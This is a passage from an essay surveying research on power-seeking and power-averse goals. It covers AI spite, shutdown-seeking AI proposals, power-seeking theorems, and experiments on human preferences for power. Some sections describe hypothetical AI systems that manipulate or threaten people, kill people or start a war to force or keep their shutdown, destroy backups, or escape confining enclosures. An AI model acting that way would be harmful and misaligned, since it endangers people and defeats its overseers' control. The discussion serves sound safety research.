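A man who dislikes inequality might refuse the first offer, because accepting would put him 70 rupees behind. That reason doesn't apply to the second offer, which would make the two men equal. Roughly one in three still refused it, giving up 10 rupees to stay 50 ahead. A positional man with a β of only 0.17 would do the same. But many of the men were generous in another choice, where 83% of the high-caste men and 53% of the low-caste men gave up 10 rupees so that their partner could have 50 more and catch up with them.

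Goals like these can also spoil cooperation. Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey had pairs of men play a game in which each earned 10 if both cooperated and 7 if neither did. If only one cooperated, he got 3 and the other got 7. A man who cares only about money should cooperate if he expects his partner to. A positional man with β above 3/7 does better by not cooperating, whatever his partner does. By the fifth round, both men cooperated in 67% of low-caste pairs but only 19% of high-caste pairs. Fehr and colleagues suspect that high-caste men's concern for status explains this. Ideas for India's *Social Identity* describes a 2018 paper on the same experiment, which involved 122 men, and suggests another explanation. The men seem to have differed in how they interpreted and responded to a loss when cooperation failed. A man who takes his partner's mistake as an insult may stop cooperating without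 any general wish to be ahead.

### Spite in AI agents

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that training could give AI systems spiteful goals. They count an agent as spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. This includes wanting revenge or to harm a particular group. They note that few people wish to harm everyone, but that the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere.

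Selecting agents on relative performance could produce such goals. If developers run several agents together and keep only the highest scorer, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. Training might then favour agents that want to do both, and more power would help them. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on their absolute scores instead, and replacing zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills. They aren't confident that this would work on a system whose goals had already gone wrong in other ways.

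They also expect spite to make conflict more likely, because a spiteful agent minds its losses less when its opponent loses too, and gets more out of winning. Suppose two agents dispute 10 units. They can take 5 each, or fight, which destroys 4 units and gives each an even chance of winning the other 6. An agent that cares only about its own share expects 3 units from fighting, 2 fewer than from settling. For an agent with β = 0.8, settling is worth 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 and fighting is worth 3 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.6, a difference of only 0.4. If its rival insists on 6 of the 10 units, the spiteful agent will fight rather than accept the remaining 4, while an agent that cares only about its own share would accept them.

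A reputation for spite can help an agent, much as the public bet helped Schelling's house buyer. The ordinary agent would accept any share above 3, while the agent with β = 0.8 holds out for nearly 4.8, so a rival that knows this has to offer more. Macé and colleagues think that training could also select for spite for this reason, and that an AI known to be less spiteful might get worse deals. They expect that effect to be fairly small, since other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is. The tactic stops working if both agents are spiteful enough. If both had β = 1.5, each would demand at least 5.4 of the 10 units, so no split would satisfy them both.

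## When an agent that wants to be weak still gains by seeking power

An agent that wants to end up with very little may do best by getting more first. A man who wants his house empty by Friday might rent a truck on Monday, even though he will then have to return the truck too. Whether a goal of being weak rules out seeking power depends on who must be weak and when.

### A tool for throwing things away

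Suppose an agent has 5 units and three turns. It can discard 1 unit each turn, or it can spend the first turn fetching a tool that raises its holdings to 8 but lets it discard up to 4 units on each later turn.

| Plan | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum of the three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard 1 a turn | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Fetch the tool, then discard 4 a turn | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

If the agent only wants its final holdings to be low, it should fetch the tool, because it will finish with nothing instead of 2. If it wants the sum over all the turns to be low, it should leave the tool alone, because the sum will be 9 instead of 12. The two plans are equally good if the agent gives the last turn 2.5 times the weight of each earlier turn.

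Some gains do hurt the agent that cares about its final holdings. If someone gave it 3 more units and nothing else, it could get down only to 5, so it would be worse off. The tool also brings 3 units, but it lets the agent finish with anything from 0 to 8 units, which includes everything from 2 to 5 that it could have had without the tool. The tool therefore gives it more power in Tarsney's simplest sense. Since the goal is about outcomes, the larger-set argument applies as usual.

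The agent might even take a risk to get the tool. Tarsney shows that if a new position extends an agent's options in every direction, an agent with any preferences among outcomes will accept some small chance of a bad result to reach it. Suppose the tool sometimes jams and leaves the agent with all 8 units. If the agent minds each final unit equally, it should fetch the tool as long as the chance of a jam is below one in four, because it then expects to finish with fewer than 2 units.

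An agent that cares about every turn can also do better with the tool. If it starts with 10 units and discards one per turn, its holdings after each turn add up to 45. With the tool, it would hold 13, 9, 5, 1 and then 0, which add up to 28. Given enough turns, the tool lowers the sum for any agent that starts with more than 6 units.

A fixed limit is stricter than a sum. An agent that must never hold more than it started with would refuse the tool no matter how large its pile was, because fetching the tool would immediately put it over the limit.

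### StarCraft and losing chess

Turner discussed a similar agent in a post about which goals developers might realistically give an AI. Turner imagined an AI playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources to build armies, and being rewarded according to the resources it had at the end, with a weight for each type. If all the weights were negative, the AI would do best by ending with as little as possible, and Turner thought it would have no real tendency to seek power.

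A commenter objected that if two players were both trying to run out of resources, each would want to destroy the other to prevent interference. Turner replied that he had assumed the opponent's behaviour was fixed. He also thought a player could quickly spend everything on units, after which the opponent couldn't force it to have more resources.

The commenter agreed that this would work in the ordinary game, but asked what would happen if the players started with far more resources. If only what they held at the end counted, they might compete for control of the game, and the winner would cripple its opponent before safely spending what it had. Even a player with no opponent would build more factories so that it could spend faster. Turner accepted that some imaginable games would be like this, but said that StarCraft II wasn't, because players don't start with huge resources.

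Both were right about the games they had in mind. If the agent in the discard example could throw away 2 units a turn without help, it would have nothing left by the third turn and the tool would be no use to it. The tool matters only when the agent has more than it can discard in time. Another commenter added that much depends on what the opponent wants, since an opponent that wanted resources might be glad to take them.

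Power is more useful to an agent that wants to be weak when an opponent resists. In one form of losing chess, a player wins by forcing the other side to deliver checkmate. According to one of Turner's readers, the first half of such a game looks much like ordinary chess. The opponent doesn't want to give checkmate, and a player with a weak position can't force it. Both sides therefore try to build a dominant position, which the stronger player can then use to make the other deliver checkmate. Similarly, once the pope refused to own things for the Franciscans, more influence over him might have helped them stay poor.

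### AI systems that want to be shut down

Being switched off is about as weak as an agent can get. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get work out of such a system, its designers would put obstacles between it and its off switch, and remove them once it had done what they asked.

For example, the designers could lock the AI's off switch in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code. An AI that couldn't hack would have to earn access by working. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, and the designers would find out, without anyone being harmed, that it had become dangerous.

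Goldstein and Robinson also expect this goal to prevent what they call *entrenchment*, in which an AI, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, keeps checking whether it has succeeded until it competes with people for resources. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking. An AI also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it has to be running to believe anything.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show how such a goal could arise from an agent's rewards. They define death as the point when the agent stops observing and acting, and death has a value of 0. An idealised agent that knows how its world works avoids any action that is certain to kill it if its rewards are never negative and it can expect some reward by staying alive. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can. Shifting the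 reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is therefore enough to turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

This agent resembles the one that adds up its holdings over every turn, since each extra moment of life leaves it worse off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its job. Goldstein and Robinson's obstacles are meant to make it useful, but they also give it a reason to want the power to overcome them. Goldstein and Robinson reply that other AIs would want the same abilities for other purposes, and that designers should make doing the work the easiest way to get shut down.

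### Forcing a shutdown

The computer scientist Nate Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an AI that wanted to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that under certain conditions agents will often try to cause or prevent their off switch being pressed, even if they have to sacrifice something to do so. The paper adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

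Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones in the hope that someone will turn it off. They think its designers could learn from this and build a new version. The designers might, for example, punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which would leave the AI running with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. Doing the work would then be a better way for the AI to get itself shut down.

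Critics of the proposal worry that an AI would do much worse things to get itself shut down. It could kill thousands of people to give the survivors a reason to shut it down. An AI that blackmailed people for money for a staple factory would risk being switched off, which would ruin its plans. That risk would not deter an AI that wanted to be shut down, because people's best defence, switching it off, would give it what it wanted.

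One suggested answer is that people should commit to immediately obeying any plausible threat of this kind. The AI would then not need to carry out its threats, but it could get out of any job by making one.

An AI that cared about other things might not make threats. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares about whether it has interfered with the switch only for the consequences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent that cared about people's wishes would not meet this condition once they had told it what they wanted. He compares it to his dog, who would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thorstad uses this to argue that an AI might accept shutdown even if it would rather stay on. The same reasoning suggests that an AI might keep working when asked, even if it would rather be off. But it gives no reason to expect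 this of Goldstein and Robinson's AI, which has no final goal other than being shut down.

### Staying shut down

An AI that wants to be off permanently also has to consider that someone might turn it back on. Critics suggest that it might disempower humanity before shutting down, or even start a nuclear war so that nobody would be left to repair it.

Goldstein and Robinson discuss a related case, in which an AI fears that if its first attempt to shut down fails, people will stop it from ever trying again. They argue that attacking humanity would be riskier for the AI than trying to shut down, because people might block the attack. People who noticed the attack could also let the AI shut down immediately. This argument works better against the fear of being kept running than against the fear of being revived, since the people who let the AI shut down could still restart it later.

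How much an AI that wants to be off would do to prevent its revival depends partly on whether it minds the delay. Suppose it loses 1 point for every day it is on. If it shuts down now, there is a 1% chance that someone will restart it and run it for 1,000 days, so it expects to lose 10 points. If spending 5 days destroying its backups would make revival impossible, it should do that first. If the chance of revival were only 0.1%, it would expect to lose 1 point and should shut down now. But an AI that cared only about ending up off for good would spend the 5 days however small the chance was, unless the attempt itself was likely to make things worse.

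An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown could still gain by seeking power. Goldstein and Robinson point out that it might set up defences before shutting down, so that nobody could disable it permanently. This is more likely if it also wants something else, such as paperclips. And if training accidentally taught it to maximise the number of times it shut down, it would need someone or something to keep turning it back on.

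Even a goal of shutting down soon may go wrong if training rewards progress towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives reward for each step towards being shut down. The agent may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting the reward. A test that measures only the final outcome can miss resistance before it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* acknowledges that its definition lets an agent resist for a time, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, provided that it shuts down later.

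In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) therefore wants the AI to shut down quickly and without changing much else. He suggests confining it in a weak enclosure inside a much stronger one, with a simple off button between the two. Any ability that would worry the AI's designers should be enough to get it out of the weak enclosure. For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down if anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet could then shut itself down at once, without needing to gather more power first.

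Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never build a dangerous AI, but it needs four assumptions. An AI must become able to escape the weak enclosure before it becomes dangerous. Developers must test a system at that intermediate level before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer admits that these are strong assumptions. A company that wanted its product to keep working might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure, until an AI was capable enough to escape both enclosures.

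### Whose power counts, and when

The agents discussed so far want to limit only their own power, but an agent may also want nobody else to have much. The table shows when an agent with each goal still gains by seeking power.

| When power counts | Only the agent's own power | Anyone's power |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | If it helps the agent finish with less | If it helps to weaken others and the agent can then give it up |
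| Throughout | If having more now means having less for long enough later | If it prevents others from having still more |
| In the act of acquiring | Never, if the rule covers every kind of power | If one acquisition prevents several by others |

Suppose an agent wants nobody to hold great power, and judges this by the largest amount that anyone holds. A rival is about to gain 20 units of power and keep them, but someone with 12 units could limit the rival to 6. If the agent does nothing, the largest holding will reach 20 and stay there. If it acquires 12 units, restrains the rival and then discards its own units, the largest holding will peak at 12 and end at 6. The agent should therefore acquire the units whether it cares about the end or the whole period.

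If restraining the rival took 25 units, the two goals would require different choices. An agent that cared only about the final outcome should still acquire the units, as long as it was sure it could give them up. An agent that cared about the largest holding at any time should not, because its own 25 units would be worse than the rival's 20.

Giving up the power may also undo what the agent achieved, because once it discards its 12 units, the rival can start growing again or another can take its place. If the agent wants nobody to hold great power, it therefore has a reason to keep enough power to enforce this. It could instead try to destroy the means of becoming powerful, but that could take more power than restraining a single rival. One permanent enforcer may therefore serve the agent's goal better, if the enforcer needs less power than others would otherwise gain.

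A rule against the agent's own acquisitions would forbid this. An agent that must never acquire power would refuse the 12 units even to stop three others from acquiring 20 each, just as Nozick's A must not kill B to save three people. If the goal were instead to minimize such acquisitions by anyone, the agent should make one to prevent three.

The line between an agent's own power and everyone else's isn't always clear. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that regards all its copies, or even similar systems, as itself. Such an AI might try to destroy the world to make sure they all stayed off.

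An AI that wanted only its own shutdown might still try to help other AIs shut down. Conitzer explains that if it chooses actions based on what they are evidence for, as Gallow's paperclip agent does, it may take its own helpfulness as a sign that similar AIs will help it in return. He suggests telling the AI to shut itself down without help from other AIs, which might remove this reason to help them.

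## How common such goals are among all possible goals

People who expect AI agents to seek power by default usually say that power helps with *most* goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can check this by listing them. Several researchers have instead calculated how likely an agent with a randomly chosen goal would be to choose the position with more options. Their answers differ considerably, mainly because they disagree about what counts as a separate outcome.

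One way to pick a goal at random is to draw a number for each outcome from the same probability distribution. Another is to start with any goal and *permute* it, which means assigning its numbers to the outcomes in every possible order. "Most goals" then means most of these orders, whichever goal we started with.

### A quarter, none or half

Suppose an agent must choose between a weak path, which leads to outcome A, and a strong path, on which it can pick B, C or D. Each goal gives the outcomes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and A has the highest value in 6 of them, so a quarter of these goals favour the weak path.

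If the strong path also offers A, an agent that likes A best can get it on either path. As in the larger-set argument, an agent then has no reason to prefer the weak path under any of the 24 orders.

In the final case, the strong path again lacks A, but the goal depends on which buttons the agent presses as well as on what it gets. On the weak path, the agent gets A whichever of three buttons it presses, and each choice of button counts as a different history. Each path now has three histories, and the best one is equally likely to be on either path, so half of random goals favour the weak path.

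An agent that favours the weak path is not necessarily harmed by power. In the first version, a quarter of the agents chose that path because it was the only way to get A. If they could also choose B, C or D, they could still have A and would be no worse off. The same is true of an agent that wants to press the middle button and get A.

To count power-averse goals, we have to let the value of A depend on what else was available. Suppose an agent that could only get A gains the options B, C and D, and it treats getting A without alternatives and getting A with alternatives as two separate outcomes. It then has five outcomes to rank: A without alternatives, which it could get only before the gain, and A with alternatives, B, C and D, which it can get only afterwards. A without alternatives ranks first in a fifth of the possible orders, so a fifth of random goals are power-averse.

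Most people would value A almost equally with or without alternatives. An agent like that loses by gaining three new options only if A is its favourite, which is true of a quarter of random goals, and it also prefers A without alternatives, which is true of half of those. An eighth of random goals are therefore power-averse, though the loss in each case is tiny. With 99 new options, the share falls to 1 in 200.

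### Swapping rewards between rooms

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general versions of the first count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agents move between a finite number of states and earn a reward that depends on their current state. In the main example, an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down for good. The agent can stay in either of the two places in the right-hand room. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one, because it has to leave the other as soon as it arrives.

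A position's power here is the reward an agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the reward for each state is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Being shut down then has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such draws. The place in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a power between these two values.

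The proofs work by swapping rewards. If going left is best for some goal, exchanging the rewards in the left-hand room with those in the right-hand room makes going right best. Each goal for which left is best can therefore be paired with one for which right is best, so left can't be best for a majority of goals. A similar argument applies to shutdown, for an agent that cares about its average reward over an endless future. For any particular state, most orders of the rewards make it best for the agent to end up somewhere else. An agent that has shut down can't leave that state, so for most orders it does best to avoid shutting down.

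This proof guaranteed only that at least half of the orders favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to three-quarters for the same example. The example has one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay, which matches the choice between A and the other three outcomes. The share grows with the number of alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man, the video-game character, to die immediately.

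These counts don't depend on the agent being good at getting what it wants. An agent that always picked the worst of A, B, C and D would also take the strong path three times out of four, since each of the four is equally likely to be the worst.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that counting every order equally doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some orders are much more likely than others.

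### Goals about what the agent sees and does

Turner later worked out how the number of such goals changes with what the goals are about. In his post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, an agent looks at a black-and-white picture and flips one pixel each turn. If it flips the first pixel on its first turn, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the picture.

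In a small version with four pixels and four turns, an agent that starts by flipping the second pixel has three turns left, with four choices in each. It can therefore produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different sequences of pictures, which end in one of 8 final pictures. If it starts by flipping the first pixel instead, the picture stays the same from then on, but the agent can still press its buttons in 64 different sequences.

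| What the goal depends on | Possibilities if the agent dies | Possibilities if it lives | Share of random goals that favour dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 8 | 1 in 9 |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 64 | 1 in 65 |
| The pictures and the agent's own acts | 64 | 64 | 1 in 2 |

Turner likewise concluded that the tendency to stay alive is moderate for goals about states, very strong for goals about sequences of observations, and absent for goals about both observations and actions. The last result holds where nothing happens by chance, and Turner doubted that chance would make much difference but did not work out the details.

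Almost all the goals behind the one-half figure in the bottom row are about exact lists of button presses, and Turner's post compares the best behaviour for such a goal to random twitching. Goals can be this arbitrary for the same reason that a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour. Rules against lying or accepting gifts are very unusual in this collection, as are ordinary goals that ignore the agent's acts, so we can infer little from the figure about how often either kind opposes power.

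The result also depends on how we describe the situation. If the picture included a record of the agent's last button press, goals about sequences of pictures would split evenly too. Turner mentions this possibility but points out that this would make it a different environment.

A reader of the post described a chess experiment by Beal and Smith that showed something like the counting effect. They gave the program a random value for every position, so the values carried no information about which positions were good. Versions that searched further ahead still consistently beat versions that searched less far, because they tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more freedom to move. Such moves lead to more positions, and a branch with more positions is more likely to contain one with an extremely high random value. A version that searched only one move ahead did not have this tendency.

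Another reader asked whether the argument from counting goals would still hold if simple goals were more likely than complicated ones. Suppose that every extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. A goal that favours dying may have 64 permuted partners that favour living, but specifying one of the 64 could take 6 more bits. Each partner would then be 1/64 as likely as the original goal, and all 64 together would be only as likely as the original. Some permutations take fewer bits to describe, so this is close to the worst case. A commenter who had defended the result withdrew part of the defence, though he still expected something similar to hold in practice.

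### An agent that dislikes everything

Designers usually reward a few features of a situation, such as the dots that Pac-Man eats, and add up the points, rather than giving every outcome its own score. Turner also studied goals like this, and found that the share served worse by gaining resources or options can be higher or lower than it is among all possible goals.

Suppose the strong path lets the agent finish with one unit of wood, iron or coal, and the weak path leaves it with nothing. The goal gives each material a weight, and having nothing scores 0. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the weak path is best only when all three are negative, or for one goal in eight. When we gave each outcome its own random value, the figure was one in four.

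If we permute the weights instead, the result depends on which weights we start with. An agent with the weights −1, −2 and −3 dislikes all three materials however we reassign these numbers, so it favours the weak path under every order.

In Turner's example, an agent's score is a weighted sum of its coordinates on a grid. Going left lets it reach (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right lets it reach (1, 0) or (1, 1). If both coordinates have a weight of −1, the positions on the left score 1 and 2, and those on the right score −1 and −2. Swapping the weights changes nothing because they are equal, so the agent still goes left. Turner's theorems don't apply because no relabelling of the coordinates turns the options on the left into those on the right. He also points out that if the only features are being alive and being dead, half the goals favour each, however many things a living agent could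 do.

An agent that dislikes every feature is not necessarily harmed by power. If the path that gives it more power also let it leave with nothing, the agent would do equally well on either path.

### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about how an agent gets its goal. His *random agent* has utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goal. He also assumes that the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. When two positions are equally good for it, it picks one at random. Tarsney then compares four senses in which one position can give more power than another.

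| How the stronger position compares | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the weaker one does, and more | Chooses it more often than not |
| It extends the weaker one's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| It offers everything the weaker one does, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Chooses it at least half the time |
| It extends the weaker one's lotteries in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Chooses it more often than not |

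The last two senses cover more cases because they let us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but they give weaker results than the first two. Suppose the weaker position leads to A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. The stronger one offers a choice between two lotteries over A, B and C, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels A and B, the weaker position's lottery becomes the first of these, so the stronger position has more power in the third sense. But an agent that prefers A to B will choose the weaker position, and one that prefers B to A will choose the stronger. A random agent is equally likely to do either.

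Many pairs of positions can't be ranked in any of the four senses, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking would work. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please might value one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1. It gets 1 from the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second. Both goals are evenhanded in Tarsney's sense, since any of the four outcomes could be the special one. So we have to know whether random agents tend to be easy or hard to please before we can say which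 position one would choose.

The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. If an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, no other position would give it more power or serve its goals better. Tarsney concludes that his results would be most informative about AI agents with a good chance of gaining such control, and much less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

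None of Tarsney's random agents has a power-averse goal, because he assumes that their goals are only about final outcomes. When they choose a position that is weaker in the third or fourth sense, they do so because they prefer the outcomes it leads to.

### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow assumes that we expect a random agent to like every possible world equally, and that its liking for a world is as likely to exceed our expectation by any given amount as to fall short by that amount. He also assumes that how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others. His description of each world includes what the agent did. From these assumptions, he proves that for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

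Even odds between any two plans are compatible with the result that three-quarters of goals favour the strong path. The agent in that example has four plans: take the weak path, or take the strong path and then pick B, C or D. The weak path beats each of the other plans for half of all goals, but it beats all three for only a quarter. The remaining three-quarters of goals favour one of the three plans that start with the strong path.

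Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to choose acts that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, an agent with random goals would wait on the first day four times out of five.

He denies that this is a tendency to stay alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so a random agent will probably play. Real dangers rarely lead to further choices like this, but the example shows that an agent can tend to choose acts that are followed by more choices without tending to survive.

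Gallow also finds that an agent whose values follow a normal distribution tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. An act certain to lead to one world has the value of that world. An act that might lead to any of several worlds is worth an average of their values, and averages vary less than single values. The more predictable act is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In one example, three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being best, although each is equally likely to be better or worse than any other.

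It is hard to say whether this favours power. Better technology might let an agent control what happens, but Gallow thinks the results of acquiring it would often be hard to predict.

He also proves that if the agent has n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act has a 50% chance of being better than any one of its n − 1 rivals. If these comparisons were independent, its chance of being better than all of them would be 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. But an act that is better than one rival is more likely to be better than the next, so the real chance is at least as high. Remaining weak will therefore be best for some random goals in any decision of this kind, although the guaranteed share falls below one in a million once there are 21 acts.

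### What the counts say about real agents

Thorstad has doubted for some time that counts like these show AI to be dangerous. His earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examined several of the theorems and their bearing on existential risk. His 2026 paper adds an example against Turner and colleagues' conclusion that uses their own method.

Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a place called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely among many states where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent could stay in three states elsewhere, three-quarters of random goals favour Dreamland. Adding more states to Dreamland would bring that share as close to 100% as we liked.

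Thorstad thinks either response to this is awkward for Turner and colleagues. If most agents would choose Dreamland, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same and treat them as one, then we can't infer what agents want from the number of states, including that they would avoid shutdown. The second response seems better. It means that before counting outcomes, we need some idea of which differences agents are likely to care about.

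Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on permutations of it. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would give him a reason to rob her, so half of the permutations favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three-quarters of the permutations would favour a crime. But having more crimes available doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because he could not easily have ended up with those other values.

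Counting permutations would be more informative if the process that gives an agent its goals were about as likely to produce one permutation as another. Thorstad argues that this is not true of an intelligent system that can learn values and has been trained reasonably well. Turner has become critical of the theorems for a related reason. In 2023 he added a note to his post on the pixel-flipping agent, calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He explained that rewards in training usually serve to adjust a system and should not be confused with the goals it ends up with.

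Someone who expects AI to seek power can agree that real goals are structured and not random. Many of the goals that people give to machines involve progress that accumulates over time. A system whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible delivers none while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, and we can see this without counting permutations. Thorstad can answer that training may also teach it not to disempower anyone for the sake of parcels. They would then disagree about which goals training produces, and counting possible goals can't settle that.

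### Whether aversion to power is as likely as attraction

Tarsney's theorems leave out preferences about the agent's own acts, but he briefly considers the effect of including them. An agent might have a basic aversion to seeking power that outweighs anything it could do with the power. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, we should think such an aversion is just as likely as a basic attraction to seeking power. Agents might then still choose power more often than not.

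The example with A, B, C and D supports him. In this version, the value of each outcome is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and half the agents get a bonus of 0.5 for taking the strong path, while the other half get a penalty of 0.5. About 98% of the agents with the bonus take the strong path, as do about 27% of those with the penalty, for 62.5% overall. The figure was 75% without bonuses and penalties, and it would be 50% if the bonus and penalty were each 1 or more. Preferences of this kind weaken the tendency towards power, but they can't reverse it as long as aversion and attraction are equally common and equally strong.

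The same assumption gives a much higher share of power-averse goals than Tarsney's theorems allow. Suppose the bonus or penalty is for being in the stronger position, however the agent got there, and that the stronger position also offers A. An agent with a penalty of 0.5 is then worse off for gaining B, C and D unless one of them is worth at least 0.5 more than A. About 73% of the agents with the penalty are worse off, or 37% of all the agents. The share of all the agents would be an eighth with a very small penalty and half with a penalty of 1 or more. But if the penalty is only for seeking the position, as in Tarsney's suggestion, an agent that receives the new options without seeking them loses nothing.

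Ignorance probably doesn't justify even odds here. Treating aversion and attraction to power for its own sake alike seems fair, but it doesn't tell us how many goals involve either. If nine goals in ten involved neither, the 37% would fall to about 4%. We also know something about real agents. For instance, developers may train a system to avoid power, which would make aversion more likely than attraction.

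Tarsney accepts that AI systems may have values that make them disinclined to seek power, and he doesn't argue that their goals will be close to random. But he points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry, so we don't need to show that most goals favour power.

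## How common such goals are among people and AI systems

Counting possible goals doesn't show how many real agents would rather have less power. Economists have tried to measure this in people by letting them decide what others will get, then seeing whether they will pay to keep that decision or to give it up.

Power here means influence over other people's outcomes, which is narrower than Tarsney's sense. It is hard to tell whether people like or dislike power itself, because it usually brings other things with it. A manager earns more than her staff, and someone who cares how money is shared has a reason to want to do the sharing. An experimenter has to rule out these other motives.

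### Deciding when the decision doesn't matter to you

Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, gave people a choice between two things they liked equally. They recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. Each participant first chose ten times between two ways of giving points to a pair of strangers. The first option always gave each stranger 2,000. The second gave one stranger 3,000 and the other an amount that a program adjusted between rounds, to find the amount at which the participant would like both options equally.

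The program assumed that people value a division at

x₁ + x₂ − γ·|x₁ − x₂|

where x₁ and x₂ are what the two strangers get and γ is how much the participant minds inequality between them. Suppose a woman likes both options equally when the second stranger gets 1,500. The equal division is worth 4,000 to her and the unequal one 4,500 − 1,500γ, so her γ is 1/3.

The participant then faced the same two options for a new pair of strangers, but this time she could either pick one herself or let another participant pick. In some rounds she lost some of her 2,000 points if she made the choice herself, and in others she earned a bonus. Since she liked both options equally, she had no reason to care who chose unless she valued choosing itself. Her choice was also private, so she couldn't use it to impress anyone.

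For 286 people, the program found no amount at which they liked both options equally. Of the other 1,514, 41.4% would give up points to make the choice, 18.8% would give up points to avoid it, and 39.8% would do neither. On average, those who liked choosing would give up 163.5 points (8.2% of what they had, or about 14 pence), and those who disliked it would give up 93.9 points (4.7%, or about 8 pence). Because these sums are small, the experiment is better evidence of how many people lean each way than of what they would do when a lot was at stake.

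If the program settled on the wrong amount, a participant would prefer one option and have an ordinary reason to choose. Such errors don't seem to explain much of the result. Among the 1,005 people whose first-stage answers were fully consistent, 45.5% were indifferent, and people were willing to pay 43.9 points on average, compared with 49.9 among all participants.

The people who valued power most put less weight on equality than the others did when dividing points. They were also more favourable to rule by a strong leader or the army, and less favourable to democracy. If the same holds outside the experiment, positions of power will tend to attract people with these views, even when the positions bring no other reward.

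### The Power Game

An earlier experiment found almost as many people who liked power but far fewer who disliked it. In *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017), 288 students at Pennsylvania State University played the Power Game. If player A did nothing, A and B each got $12.30. A could instead pay to set B's payment anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The price ranged from $2 to minus 25 cents, and at the lowest price A received 25 cents for agreeing to set B's payment.

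Someone might pay because she wants B to have a particular amount, so the game has a second part to test this. Suppose A paid $1 and gave B $5. She later chooses between $11.30 for herself and $5 for B, or $12.30 for each of them. If she wanted B to get $5, she should choose the first option. She should choose the second if she had paid for the pleasure of deciding, because giving up $1 no longer gives her any more control over the outcome. When the price had been above zero, players switched to the equal split in 55.3% of cases.

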